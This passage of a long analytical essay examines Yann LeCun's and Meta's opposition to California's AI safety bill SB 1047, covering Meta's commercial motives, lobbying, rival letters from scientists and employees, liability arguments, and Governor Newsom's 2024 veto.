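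Neither letter discussed how the test records that the bill required could affect lawsuits. If something went wrong, the victims' lawyers could have used the records to show what the company knew before release, which they would have to find out for themselves in an ordinary negligence case. The same records would have been a careful developer's best defence. But for a company deciding whether to publish a powerful model for free, they would have made an existing legal risk more likely to cost it money. This is probably the most persuasive reason to think that the bill would have changed behaviour even where it required no more care than the common law.

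### The attack on the bill's backers

LeCun also attacked the people behind SB 1047. The Creati.ai item of 1 July reported that he had exposed the bill's author as Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a "doomsday cult master" who posed as the director of an academic think tank. This cannot be right, because Wiener was the author and the item itself describes Weiss-Blatt as a specialist in how the media cover technology.

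LeCun almost certainly meant Dan Hendrycks, an AI researcher at the Center for AI Safety. Mowshowitz wrote that same week that LeCun had attacked Hendrycks, a consultant on the bill, for "disguising himself as an academic". According to Astral Codex Ten, Hendrycks's organisation was one of three co-sponsors responsible for many of the bill's details and much of its support. Perhaps LeCun had shared a post in which Weiss-Blatt criticised Hendrycks, and the item confused the two. That item is the only source for the phrase "doomsday cult master", and since it named the wrong person, the phrase is not safe to quote as LeCun's.

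The milder accusation was also poor. Mowshowitz replied that Hendrycks is a heavily cited academic. Other opponents attacked the movement around him, effective altruism, which devotes much of its attention to the chance that AI might destroy humanity. Fortune reported that when someone circulated a list of the bill's supporters with links to the movement, Y Combinator's chief executive, Garry Tan, dismissed it as "EA just doing EA things". Some had tried to show that Hendrycks stood to gain from the bill through his shares in an AI company. He gave away the shares, which Astral Codex Ten values at about $20 million.

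LeCun was right that people who fear an AI catastrophe helped to write the bill, and legislators were entitled to know it. But leaders of the other two co-sponsors, Encode Justice and Economic Security Project Action, told Lovely that they were far more worried about disasters well short of human extinction, and so did Wiener. The bill's text fits their account better than LeCun's. Its definition of a critical harm would have covered a cyberattack that did $500 million of damage to a power grid, and someone could want a company to test for that without believing in any kind of doomsday.

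## Summer 2024: Meta's interest, its lobbying and the claim about incumbents

LeCun attacked the motives of the people behind SB 1047, but his employer, Meta, also had a stake in the bill. Meta had gone further than its American competitors in publishing large models, and Mark Zuckerberg had told investors why giving them away was good for the company.

### Why Meta gave its models away

Meta (2024) reported that advertising brought in $38.3 billion of its $39.1 billion in revenue in the second quarter of 2024, or 98 per cent. OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to their models, so they would lose customers if they gave the weights away, whereas Meta had few such sales to lose. Zuckerberg made this point in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, the essay he published with Llama 3.1 on 23 July. He said that releasing Llama "doesn't undercut our revenue, sustainability, or ability to invest in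 research" as it would for closed companies (quoted in Fortune, 2025).

He had given investors a fuller account on 1 February, six days before Wiener introduced the bill. In Meta's *Fourth Quarter 2023 Results Conference Call* (2024), he described a long-standing strategy of publishing general infrastructure, which now included Llama, while keeping products built on it, such as the assistant in Meta's apps, proprietary. He expected outside developers to make the models safer and cheaper to run. If Llama became an industry standard, Meta could also add other people's improvements to its products more easily. He said openness helped with hiring too, because researchers like to work on systems that many people use. He thought Meta gave up little by publishing its models, since other open models would be available anyway and Meta's data and products would still set it apart.

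In July, Mark Zuckerberg added a defensive reason. He told investors in Meta's *Second Quarter 2024 Results Conference Call* (2024) that the company needed the best models for its apps and did not want to "get constrained by what competitors will let us do". His essay gave the example of Apple, whose rules had limited what Meta could build for iPhones.

Meta could have avoided that dependence by building Llama and keeping it private. But Zuckerberg argued that a model also needs tools, chips and software that work well with it, and that outsiders will build these only for a widely used model. He cited the Open Compute Project, through which Meta shares designs for data-centre hardware. Suppliers standardised on the designs, which he said had saved Meta billions of dollars.

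A good free model also limits what rivals can charge for theirs. Platformer's *Meta unleashes its Llama* described the release of Llama 3.1 as an ambitious effort to shape the industry in Meta's favour.

The licence fits this reading. Llama 3.1 kept Llama 2's rule that companies with more than 700 million monthly users needed Meta's permission, which it could refuse at its sole discretion, according to the text reproduced in Mitchell's *Llama 3 versus LLama 3.1 License Terms* (2024). The test applied only on the release date, so a start-up that later grew past the limit could keep using that version. The clause therefore affected only a handful of companies that were already that large, most of them Meta's competitors. When Meta first used it, Fortune (2023) thought it was at odds with the altruistic tone of the announcement. The clause makes little difference to LeCun's argument about start-ups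 and universities, which could use the model freely, but it shows that Meta was not giving up control as an end in itself.

Zuckerberg's July call also shows how directly SB 1047 would have affected Meta. Llama 3.1 was too small for the bill, but he said that Llama 4 would probably need almost ten times as much computing as Llama 3. If he meant the largest Llama 3 model, that comes to

10 × (3.8 × 10^25) = 3.8 × 10^26 operations

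or nearly four times the bill's threshold. At the price of computing in the worked example above, the training run would have cost about $285 million, so the model would have passed the cost threshold as well. Meta was therefore planning to train, probably within a year, a model to which all the bill's duties would apply, including the ban on releasing it if an unreasonable risk remained.

Meta's case for open models could still be right, since a policy can serve both a company and the public. But Meta's commitment lasted only as long as the policy suited its business. It moved towards closed models in 2025, and by August 2026 it was promising to publish weights again, starting with Muse Spark 1.2, its most advanced model on the market, according to Fortune (2026).

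### Rob Sherman's letter

On 25 June 2024 Rob Sherman, Meta's vice president and deputy chief privacy officer for policy, sent Wiener a five-page letter about the bill. *Big Tech and the little guy*, a Politico newsletter (Korte and Gardiner, 2024), reported that the letter also went to Governor Newsom's staff and key legislators, and that Meta had never before spoken out about AI regulation at the state level. The bill's 20 June version, then current, already included the $100 million threshold and a narrower shutdown duty.

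Sherman wrote that Meta shared the aim of developing the most capable models safely, but that the bill "fundamentally misunderstands" AI. His first specific objection, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*, was that the bill's testing requirements created "a mandate to meet standards that don't exist", because industry and governments were still working out which benchmarks to use.

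LeCun was right that nobody had agreed on what counted as passing a test. But the bill let developers choose their own tests, and Meta already had testing experience from Llama 2.

Sherman also objected that the bill would make developers liable for situations they were not equipped to prevent and that it placed "unrealistic obligations on open source providers". He argued that these rules together would discourage companies from publishing their models and might leave the market with only a handful. Start-ups and small businesses would then lose an important way to compete.

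Wiener replied the same day, saying that the bill did not cover start-ups or ban open-source releases. Both statements were true, but neither addressed Sherman's point about start-ups that build on other companies' models.

Sherman and LeCun made similar predictions, but LeCun's were much stronger.

| Subject | Sherman, 25 June | LeCun, June and July |
|---|---|---|
| Safety tests | No agreed benchmarks exist | Not mentioned |
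| Liability | Developers would answer for situations they cannot prevent | No specific clause mentioned |
| Open models | The bill would discourage releases | It "would essentially kill open source AI" |
| Start-ups | They would lose a key way to compete | They "will just die" |
| California | The bill would deter innovation | Possibly the end of the state's technology industry |
| Meta | Unrealistic duties for companies that publish models | "Meta will be fine" |

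The last row matters most for judging LeCun's account of who had something to lose. Meta would have been fine in the sense that it could afford to comply and could have kept Llama 4 private without losing much revenue. But it would have had to either give up a strategy that Zuckerberg considered valuable or publish under a duty that Meta's own policy office called unrealistic. By leaving out that choice, LeCun's remark made the opposition to SB 1047 look more selfless than it was.

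### Lobbyists, trade groups and the AI Alliance

Meta and Google had been watching the bill for months before June. Korte and Gardiner reported that the two companies had mostly let trade groups such as TechNet and Chamber of Progress speak for them. Chamber of Progress (2024) had written against the bill in April. Its state lobbying report for July to September, listed by California Target Book, includes SB 1047 among dozens of measures. Other groups joined in August and September, including NetChoice, which has Meta and Google as members, and a coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce.

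A joint letter published by NetChoice (2024) urged Newsom to veto the bill and called the catastrophes it was meant to prevent theoretical, because no one had used a general model to cause mass casualties. This was accurate, but it was a weaker argument against safety tests, since the tests were meant to prevent the first case. On 6 September the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) and its partners complained to Newsom of "unrealistic guarantees" and of liability "regardless of culpability". Both complaints were overstated, because by then the bill mainly required reasonable care.

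State records don't show how much Meta spent on fighting SB 1047, because California requires companies that employ lobbyists to report their total spending and the measures they lobbied on, but not the amount for each measure. Google, for example, spent $10.7 million from July to September 2024, nearly ninety times as much as in the same period of 2023 (CalMatters, 2024), but its filing covered more than 30 bills without a breakdown, according to LAist. SB 1047 was one of Google's priorities, though the surge came during a separate fight over whether Google should pay news outlets. Google spent more than any other employer of lobbyists in the state that quarter, so Meta must have spent less than $10.7 million on all its California lobbying that quarter.

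Meta also had an ally in the AI Alliance, which it had launched with IBM in December 2023. The other founding members and collaborators included Intel, Oracle, Hugging Face, CERN, NASA and several universities. In May 2024, about a month before Sherman wrote his letter, the Alliance published a statement against SB 1047. It warned that the bill seemed intended to freeze open-source AI at its 2024 level. Like LeCun, it mainly recommended that regulators turn from the development of models to their applications, especially those that pose high risks to public safety.

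The Alliance asked for three changes if legislators kept the bill's structure: a limited duty exemption that responsible open-source developers could use, duties that applied only where the developer had control, and specific exceptions for open models released with adequate safeguards. Starting in June, the legislature limited the shutdown duty to cases where the developer had control. It abolished the limited duty exemption rather than making it usable for these developers, and it did not grant the requested exceptions for open models. In a later statement calling for a veto, the Alliance said its concerns remained, although legislators had by then resolved the one about the shutdown duty.

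Some organisations with no advertising business to protect shared some of these worries. On 8 August Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024) wrote to Wiener that they supported the goal of responsible development but thought the bill needed significant improvement to avoid harming the open-source community. Hugging Face was not neutral, because it hosts open models and had joined the AI Alliance, but EleutherAI is a non-profit research group and Mozilla had no model at the bill's scale. Their letter is good evidence that people could have sincere doubts about the bill's effect on open models. The three organisations asked for a better bill, however, so those doubts did not lead everyone to LeCun's conclusion.

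### How independent was LeCun?

LeCun spoke about regulation both as a scientist and as a Meta executive. He testified to the Senate on Meta's behalf and signed the 2023 Mozilla statement under the company's name. Blumenthal and Hawley had already pointed out that he considered open models important to Meta's commercial success, so he did not hide the company's interest in them.

The best evidence that LeCun believed his arguments is that he also made them before and after the debate over SB 1047. In the summer of 2021, well before the first Llama model, he told AFP that he preferred to regulate applications of AI rather than the technology itself. Facebook already employed him then, so the statement does not show that he formed this view independently of the company. Even so, he cannot have invented the principle to protect Llama or defeat SB 1047. He also continued to argue for open models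 after he left Meta.

LeCun may also have influenced Meta's position. He had led its AI research for years, and Zuckerberg told investors that openness helped Meta recruit the researchers it wanted. Companies that hire scientists who want to publish tend to adopt a policy of publishing and then defend it.

The public statements alone do not establish that Meta and LeCun coordinated. Sherman wrote after the AI Alliance had made most of the same points and before LeCun's two best-known posts on the bill. This order is consistent with a planned campaign, but also with several people at one company disliking the bill for the same reasons. If anything, LeCun's tone suggests that he wrote on his own behalf. Sherman wrote of discouraging releases and deterring innovation, while LeCun said the bill could end California's technology industry, a claim that would have been little help to a policy office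 trying to win amendments. This evidence is weak, because companies sometimes welcome a supporter who can say what they cannot.

LeCun had judged others more harshly on similar evidence, accusing Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of seeking regulatory capture. By that standard, his own opposition to SB 1047 would count as lobbying for Meta. His claim that the bill would leave AI in the hands of a few large companies most needs checking, because it made a complaint by one of the largest look like a defence of smaller companies.

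### Would the bill have entrenched the largest companies?

Most large AI companies gave little public sign that they expected SB 1047 to protect them from competition. Alice Friend, Google's head of policy on AI and emerging technology, wrote to legislators in June that the bill would undercut innovation while doing little about known risks. A CalMatters article republished by Local News Matters quoted Google's warning that California would become "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI, and reported that Meta and Microsoft had also sent lengthy letters. OpenAI came out against the bill in August and argued for federal rules instead. Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticised any specific provision, according to a summary on the website Longterm Wiki.

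*California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* (Goldman, 2024) reports that in June, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called regulation like SB 1047 premature on a podcast and said the industry should first agree on its own policies for increasingly capable models. Anthropic then offered to support the bill if legislators made several amendments, including removing the Frontier Model Division. After they made many of these changes in August, Anthropic told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though it was not certain. Elon Musk backed the bill later that month, although his company xAI was building models large enough to fall under it.

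Supporters of the bill could point to these positions and ask why Google and OpenAI would fight a law that was good for them. This is a reasonable question, but a company's opposition shows only that it expects to be worse off. A rule can cost a large company money and still hurt its competitors more. Suppose a rule costs every company in a market K dollars a year, and a small rival cannot afford it and closes. If a large company takes over S dollars of the rival's yearly sales and earns a margin m on them, its profit changes by

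m × S − K

If K is $10 million, m is 30 per cent and the rival had sales of $50 million, the large company gains $15 million by winning all of those sales, pays $10 million and ends up $5 million better off. If it wins only $20 million of them, it gains $6 million and ends up $4 million worse off. In the second case it would sincerely oppose the rule even though the rule had removed a competitor. These invented figures show how LeCun's claim could be true even though Google opposed the bill. Anthropic's and Musk's support does not prove the claim, since a company may back a rule because its leaders think the danger is real.

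The example depends on the small company having to pay. Under the bill's $100 million threshold, an ordinary start-up would have paid nothing, while Google, Meta and OpenAI would have had to test, report and hire auditors. The National Venture Capital Association (NVCA, 2024) told legislators that compliance falls hardest on small teams with few resources. That is true of most regulation and a good reason for a threshold, which this bill already had. In direct costs, SB 1047 would have put large companies at a disadvantage to small ones.

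The threshold could still have protected the leading developers from companies about to join them. A developer that raised its spending on a training run from $95 million to $105 million, and used enough operations, would have taken on all the duties at once. If these cost a hypothetical $5 million a year, they would add 5 per cent to a training budget of $100 million but only half a per cent to one of $1 billion, so some companies might have stayed below the threshold. But a company that can spend $100 million on computing for one model can probably also pay for tests and an audit, and the largest developers had an advantage of hundreds of millions of dollars over it before any law applied. Falling computing prices would also have allowed companies to train more capable models each year without reaching the threshold.

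Dan Hendrycks thought the bill would add little burden for anyone it covered. According to Goldman, he told Bloomberg that most companies were already doing safety tests to comply with Biden's executive order, and that the bill would simply make this a law that no later administration could rescind. Goldman also reported a better objection from Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face, who sympathised with the aim of making developers more accountable. Jernite pointed out that public bodies, charities or coalitions of researchers might one day train a covered model. They would have the same duties as Google without its revenue, and the scientific value of their work would not exempt them. In 2024 this was mostly a concern about the future, because such groups rarely had $100 million for a single training run.

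A group of House Science Committee Democrats took almost the opposite view of the threshold, arguing that if only a few major companies had to comply, those companies might influence the regulators to protect their own power. Regulated companies often try this, but the final text limited what they could gain. A large company that captured the state agency could have weakened the standards for auditors or shaped the official guidance. The agency had no power over the $100 million threshold, so the company could not have used it to extend the bill to start-ups that trained cheaper models.

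The remaining possibility is the one LeCun had in mind, that Meta and others would stop publishing large models and start-ups would have to buy access from closed companies. Without large open models, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic could have gained customers and raised prices, but Meta, one of the largest companies in the world, would have lost influence. LeCun's claim is therefore more accurate as a prediction about sellers of closed models than about incumbents in general. Two of the three companies best placed to profit opposed the bill.

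Start-ups might also have used open models from abroad. Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor and co-founder of the AI company Databricks, told CalMatters that if SB 1047 passed, foreign open models, probably Chinese ones, would overtake American ones within a year. Three of the six best open models on Chatbot Arena, a ranking he had helped to devise, already came from China. Databricks published open models, so Stoica had an interest in the outcome too. But if he was right, American start-ups would still have had good open models to build on, and American developers of open models, above all Meta, would have been the most likely to lose ground.

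## August and September 2024: the scientists divide and the governor vetoes the bill

By August 2024 most of the largest AI companies had taken public positions on SB 1047. Scientists then publicly took opposing sides in magazine articles and letters to Governor Newsom, and LeCun claimed that most of his field agreed with him.

### Li's article and Bengio's reply

Fei-Fei Li, who built the ImageNet collection of labelled pictures, opened the exchange on 6 August with *'The Godmother of AI'* (Li, 2024), an article for Fortune. She argued that the bill would hurt universities, the public sector and small companies most. It would hold developers liable for misuse, she wrote, although nobody can predict every use of a model. She also argued that its "kill switch" would make people afraid to build on open models that might later be deleted, and that universities would suffer because their students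 and researchers depend on such models.

Li was writing about the text of 3 July, and her first two points describe it badly. The psychologist Gary Marcus replied to the first in *Dear Fei-Fei*, pointing out that developers had to put reasonable safeguards in place against a short list of disasters, which does not require predicting every use. As for the second, the kill switch, developers probably had no duty to shut down copies on other people's machines, though the wording was unclear until later in August. Even after the clarification, the law professor Mark Lemley worried that open developers could not ensure that an "off switch" worked on altered copies. He was speaking in Stanford Law School's *Is a “Rogue AI” Catastrophe Coming?*, an interview about the bill that awaited Newsom's decision.

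Li's point about universities was better, since they would lose out if companies published fewer models. She admitted that academic models fell below the bill's threshold, but like Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face, she thought more public money might one day allow universities to build models above it.

She had a business interest that the article did not mention. Her start-up, World Labs, had raised $230 million, according to Fortune (2024), and the journalist Garrison Lovely noted that Andreessen Horowitz, one of the bill's loudest opponents, had backed the company. The bill would hardly have affected World Labs itself, because it would have covered a model only if the company spent more than 40 per cent of that money on computing for it. But readers could reasonably have expected to learn of the connection.

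LeCun posted that Li agreed with "the overwhelming majority of AI scientists". Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the Turing Award with LeCun, supported the bill. On 15 August, the day Wiener announced his last large set of amendments, Bengio (2024) called the bill a bare minimum in *Yoshua Bengio: California’s AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation*. He wrote that it let companies assess their own risks and choose their own tests, and that it required little beyond what the leading companies had already promised. He wanted those promises made binding so that careful companies would not lose ground to careless ones. According to a note under the article, Wiener's office had helped to arrange it.

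Bengio said that he had supported open source all his life but did not think it good in every circumstance. He gave the example of an open model that people were using on a massive scale to generate child sexual abuse images. The developer's terms forbade this but did not stop it, and nobody could withdraw the model after its release. The example is not evidence that SB 1047 would have helped, because the bill's definition of critical harm did not include that crime.

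He was franker than Wiener about what the bill would mean for open developers. He called the duties light in general, but wrote that for open models much more advanced than those of 2024, compliance would "not be a trivial box-checking exercise". He thought this was right because he wanted a democratic process to decide how much risk is acceptable, instead of leaving the most reckless company to decide for everyone. He and LeCun therefore agreed that the bill might keep some future models closed, but disagreed about whether that would be a loss.

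### The employees' letter, Hinton and LeCun's answer

On 9 September, with the bill on Newsom's desk, current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta published a statement urging him to sign. Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) reported around 120 signatories. Tech.co's *AI Workers Rebel Against Employers to Back Safety Bill* counted 113 and cited a San Francisco Standard report that 37 still worked for companies opposing the bill: 19 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and three at Meta. The other signatories included Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Jan Leike, a former OpenAI researcher.

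The signatories wrote that the most powerful models might soon pose severe risks, such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and wider access to biological weapons. Their opinion deserves some weight because staff at these companies often see models before the public does, and 37 of them were contradicting their employers. But the warning was a forecast, and they published no test results to support it.

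Geoffrey Hinton endorsed the letter the next day. In a statement that Wiener's office later circulated, he called the bill's approach "very sensible" and said that 40 years earlier nobody, himself included, would have predicted how far AI would come.

LeCun answered within a day, according to VentureBeat. He wrote that many of the bill's supporters had a "distorted view" of what AI would soon be able to do. He put this down to inexperience, naivety about how hard the next steps would be, and "wild overestimates of their employer's lead".

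That explanation does not fit Hinton or Bengio, who had long experience and did not work for an AI company, though it might fit a young engineer at OpenAI. The employees also had not based their case on their companies' lead. A model can help an attacker whether or not its developer is ahead of its rivals.

LeCun's post also did not explain why slow progress would be a reason to reject the bill. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who had just finished two years' leave at OpenAI, raised this point in his blog post *In Support of SB 1047*. He told a sceptical reader that anyone who finds serious harm from current models absurd should not mind liability that applies only when such harm occurs. This is largely right about penalties and damages. But a developer would have had to pay for tests, audits and record-keeping even if no harm occurred, and would have got little for the money if LeCun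 was right about the pace of progress. These costs were small beside a $100 million training run. LeCun's forecast therefore supports the view that the bill was unnecessary much better than it supports his earlier claim that the bill would kill open-source AI.

### Did most AI scientists oppose the bill?

LeCun gave no figures for his "overwhelming majority", and no survey seems to have asked AI researchers about SB 1047. The nearest evidence is an unnamed recent survey cited in *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office. In that survey, 70 per cent of AI researchers wanted the field to give safety research more priority, and 73 per cent had "substantial" or "extreme" concern that AI would fall into the hands of dangerous groups.

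These figures make it unlikely that most researchers thought misuse was a fantasy. They are weak evidence of what researchers thought of the bill, because a researcher can worry about misuse and still think a particular law is badly drafted. Mozilla and Li both took roughly that position. Wiener's office also claimed that repeated polls showed overwhelming public support, but public opinion is not evidence of what scientists thought.

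Both sides collected signatures. LeCun signed the opponents' *Open Letter*, which asked Newsom to veto the bill and listed him 208th, as a professor at New York University. He had signed Mozilla's statement the year before with Meta as his affiliation.

| | Academics' letter for the bill | Open letter for a veto |
|---|---|---|
| Entries | 81 | 228, with at least four people listed twice |
| Professors, including emeritus | 29 | 9 |
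| Other large groups | 37 doctoral students | Founders, executives, investors and engineers |
| Well-known signatories | Hinton, Bengio, Stuart Russell | LeCun, Ion Stoica, Surya Ganguli |

The letter urging a veto had more names, while the other had more professors, some of them in law and philosophy. Neither count shows which side most researchers took, because people chose whether to sign. Suppose that 6,000 researchers favour a bill and 4,000 oppose it. If 1 per cent of the supporters and 3 per cent of the opponents sign letters, the letters will have 60 and 120 names, and the minority will look twice as large as the majority. Signing rates can easily differ this much, depending on who hears about a letter and who is willing to sign in public.

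The lists rule out a near-consensus among the best-known researchers. The two researchers who shared the Turing Award with LeCun supported the bill, as did Russell, while several distinguished computer scientists at Berkeley and Stanford opposed it. LeCun may have been right that more scientists opposed the bill than supported it, but he had no evidence that an overwhelming majority opposed it.

### When a criminal uses the model

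The academics also answered LeCun's main argument. In *Open Letter Supporting SB1047 from Academics*, Russell, Hinton, Bengio and the other signatories agreed that anyone who deploys AI in a dangerous setting should be responsible for the risk, and noted that SB 1047 would not prevent such a rule. But if someone with no regard for the law uses a model to do massive damage, they asked, "what is the 'application'?" Rules on products do not cover that case. The academics thought the cost should fall on those best placed to prevent the harm. The attacker should be punished but can rarely pay for $500 million of damage, and a developer that tests its model before release may be able to prevent it.

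One of their supporting arguments was too strong. They claimed that liability can stop a developer from releasing a model only if the developer itself believes the risk is too high. Suppose releasing a model would earn a company $20 million, benefit the public by $200 million, and cause an expected $50 million in harm. The release is worthwhile, but a company that had to pay for all the harm would expect to lose $30 million, so it would keep the model closed. This problem is worst for open-weight developers because they give most of the benefit away. A standard of reasonable care reduces the problem, since a court should count the public's gain when it decides whether the release was careless. But a developer that expects courts to make mistakes may still hold back.

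Opponents answered the academics' question well by pointing out that the criminal is already liable and that the law does not usually blame the maker of his tools. Travis Porco, who signed the veto letter, wrote that nobody expects carmakers to answer for criminals who misuse cars. Mark Surman, Mozilla's president, told Roll Call (*Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill*, 2024) that the bill was like forbidding people to produce raw materials because someone might make something dangerous from them. Making companies liable for their customers' crimes would also hurt honest customers, who would pay more or lose the product, because a company that sells to millions of people cannot tell which few are criminals.

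American courts have accepted this reasoning even after a massacre. Victims of the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing sued the company that had made the bomb's ammonium nitrate, a common fertiliser. In *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives* (1998), a federal appeals court threw out the case, holding that the company could not have foreseen the attack and that the bombers' crime broke the chain of causation.

But a product's general usefulness does not exempt its manufacturer from taking care. In *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916), New York's highest court held that Buick owed a duty of care to a driver who had bought his car from a dealer. A wheel with rotten spokes had collapsed, and although another company had made the wheel, Buick could have found the fault by inspecting it. The case against Boeing after the attacks of 11 September 2001 is a closer parallel because it involved a crime as well as an alleged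 defect. Families argued that Boeing should have designed cockpit doors that hijackers could not easily force, and in 2003 a federal judge in New York refused to dismiss the claim. He ruled that the hijackers' guilt did not automatically excuse Boeing, but he did not decide whether the company had been careless.

Legislators can also create such a duty where courts have not. A 2022 California law requires gun companies to use reasonable controls to keep their products from traffickers and people barred from owning them. The attorney general and people harmed by a violation can sue. A gun is a much more specialised tool than a language model, but the law resembles SB 1047 in holding the company responsible for its own precautions without excusing the criminal.

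The toolmaker argument is therefore a good presumption, but it weakens when misuse is foreseeable, the possible harm is enormous and the maker can reasonably do something about it. A hammer that cannot hurt anyone would be useless, but a developer can at least find out what its model does without safeguards. The Oklahoma ruling also rested partly on the court's view that very few people could obtain the ingredients and build such a bomb. A model that supplied the skill to build one would remove that reason.

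Aaronson described such a case, in which a company's own tests show that its model can help almost anyone start a pandemic. The company trains the model to refuse and publishes the weights, a second person removes the refusals in a day, and a third uses the model to kill ten million people. Aaronson held that the company and the second person were guilty of something like reckless endangerment, and that a law that kept the company from publishing would be working as intended. LeCun's principle gives no obvious way to act against the company before the deaths. He could reply that no such model existed. That was true of the models released by then, but it left open what the law should do if one appeared.

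Nick Moran, a reader of Aaronson's blog, noted that the bill's definition of a derivative included copies changed by means other than fine-tuning and copies combined with other software, with no limit on what the person making the changes spent. He thought that no developer could test for all of this, and that the bill therefore in effect outlawed publishing a covered model's weights. But most of the bill's duties required only reasonable care, and it excluded harm from a combination of programs if the model had not materially contributed to it. Moran was still right that a developer could not know how much testing courts would expect.

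Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, another signatory of the veto letter, also warned that developers would all copy the same precautions because imitation would be their safest defence. Safety methods would then stop improving and might all fail in the same way. The academics expected the opposite, because reasonable care becomes more demanding as methods improve. *The T.J. Hooper* (1932) supports their view. Two tugboats without working radios missed the weather warnings and lost their barges in a storm, and Judge Learned Hand held the owners responsible even though most tugs had no radios either. The bill likewise made comparison with other companies only one factor among several, so copying would have helped a developer in court without guaranteeing that it won.

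### The letters from Congress

Eight California Democrats in the US House of Representatives wrote to Newsom on 15 August, an unusual step in a dispute over a state bill. Zoe Lofgren led the group, which included Anna Eshoo and Ro Khanna. They wrote that methods for finding and reducing AI risks were "still in their infancy" and that the bill neglected present harms such as deepfakes, according to Roll Call. They also thought it unreasonable to expect developers to control everything users do with their products. Nancy Pelosi also opposed the bill, calling it "well-intentioned but ill informed" (Fortune, 2024).

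Lofgren and Eshoo wrote again four days later, this time to the speaker of the State Assembly, Robert Rivas. They acknowledged that the August amendments had improved the bill and said they would support its protection for whistleblowers. But they still opposed the bill, partly because it would push developers towards closed models. In their letter, published by the House Science Committee Democrats, they proposed controlling the physical tools needed to make biological, chemical and nuclear weapons.

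Controlling laboratory equipment is a sensible policy for those weapons, and it would work whether the attacker learned from a model or a textbook. By proposing it, the two members also accepted part of the academics' principle, because such controls put duties on suppliers whose customers are nearly all honest. The proposal would do nothing about cyberattacks, which need only a computer.

They were less convincing when they argued that a developer could publish a model in another state and reach California through the internet. The bill would still have covered a developer that left California but did business there. A foreign company with no business in the state could have ignored the bill, so the objection is stronger for Chinese models than for models from Texas.

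Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, one of the bill's co-sponsors, replied in *Setting the Record Straight* that it was surprising for members of a deadlocked Congress to try to obstruct a state. Bengio had cited the same deadlock to defend state action. Pelosi and the eight members all belonged to Newsom's party, so their opposition made a veto easier for him to defend.

### Newsom's veto message

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, gave several reasons, and only some of them resemble LeCun's.

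| Newsom's message | LeCun's position |
|---|---|
| The bill ignored whether a system is used in high-risk settings, for critical decisions or with sensitive data | Very similar: governments should regulate applications |
| Smaller, specialised models may be as dangerous as the largest | Opposed: this points towards rules for more models |
| Rules must follow evidence about how AI's abilities are developing | Partly similar: he thought supporters misjudged the pace of progress |
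| Safety protocols must be adopted before a catastrophe, with enforceable penalties | Opposed, if the protocols apply to models |
| No mention of open source or open weights | His main concern |

Newsom complained that the bill applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them. This was true for the developer, which had to test its model even if customers used it only to summarise emails, but the customers had no duties under the bill. A developer that publishes weights cannot know where people will use them, so a rule based on where they are used comes too late to affect the release. Newsom did not discuss that problem, or the criminal the academics had in mind.

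The objection about small models was well founded. The NTIA had found the same weakness in Biden's order, and Dean Ball told VentureBeat that the bill's threshold would miss recent models such as OpenAI's o1. But a law that addressed this objection would suit LeCun less than SB 1047 did. It would have to cover any model with dangerous abilities, including many that universities and start-ups publish, which the $100 million threshold exempted.

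Wiener mocked Newsom's veto message for saying that the bill both went too far and did not go far enough. The two complaints are compatible, since Newsom wanted the law to follow a system's actual risk and thought size was a poor guide to it. He did not say how officials would learn the risk of a new model. One way is to require its developer to test it. SB 1047 would have done this, using size only to decide which developers had to run tests.

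In his veto message, Newsom agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" and rejected the view that California had no role to play. He added that a state law might well be needed if Congress did not act. LeCun called the veto "sensible", according to VentureBeat's *California AI bill veto could allow smaller devs, models to flourish*, but Newsom had not promised to leave models unregulated.

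### How much did LeCun affect the outcome?

A few days later, Andrew Ng thanked LeCun in *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source*, a letter to his readers that began "We won!". Ng listed him among the people who had helped to defeat the bill and called him "a powerful advocate for open research and open source". This is the most direct evidence that LeCun influenced the outcome, but it comes from an ally who was sharing out credit. Ng thanked many others, writing that Martin Casado had organised the community, that Garry Tan had brought Y Combinator into the fight, and that Li and her Stanford institute had "connected with politicians", but he did not say that LeCun had spoken to any politicians.

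Li's influence is easier to trace. Lovely reported in *With Newsom's Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy* that the congressional letter of 15 August and Pelosi's statement both cited Li's article prominently. When Newsom announced the veto, he said he was working with Li and other researchers on next steps, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024).

The congressional correspondence refers to LeCun only indirectly. Lofgren and Eshoo did not name him, but they cited the 2023 Mozilla statement, which he had signed, to support their claim that openness is critical to transparency and safety. Newsom's objection about where a system is deployed resembles LeCun's argument, but Ng had made the same argument in TIME, as had the AI Alliance in its statement against the bill, so the resemblance does not establish where Newsom got the idea.

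Newsom had other reasons to veto the bill, and could have done so even if LeCun had never posted about it. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it, as did San Francisco's mayor, London Breed. Newsom began his veto message by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

LeCun probably did help the bill's opponents in a more general way. Because he opposed the bill, supporters could cite only two of the three scientists who had shared the 2018 Turing Award. Newspapers could report a dispute among scientists, where they might otherwise have reported one between scientists and companies. That made it easier for politicians to treat the danger as unsettled. But in public the politicians cited Li rather than LeCun, and she had ended her article by offering to help Wiener write a better law.

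## January to July 2025: DeepSeek, the Paris summit and Geneva

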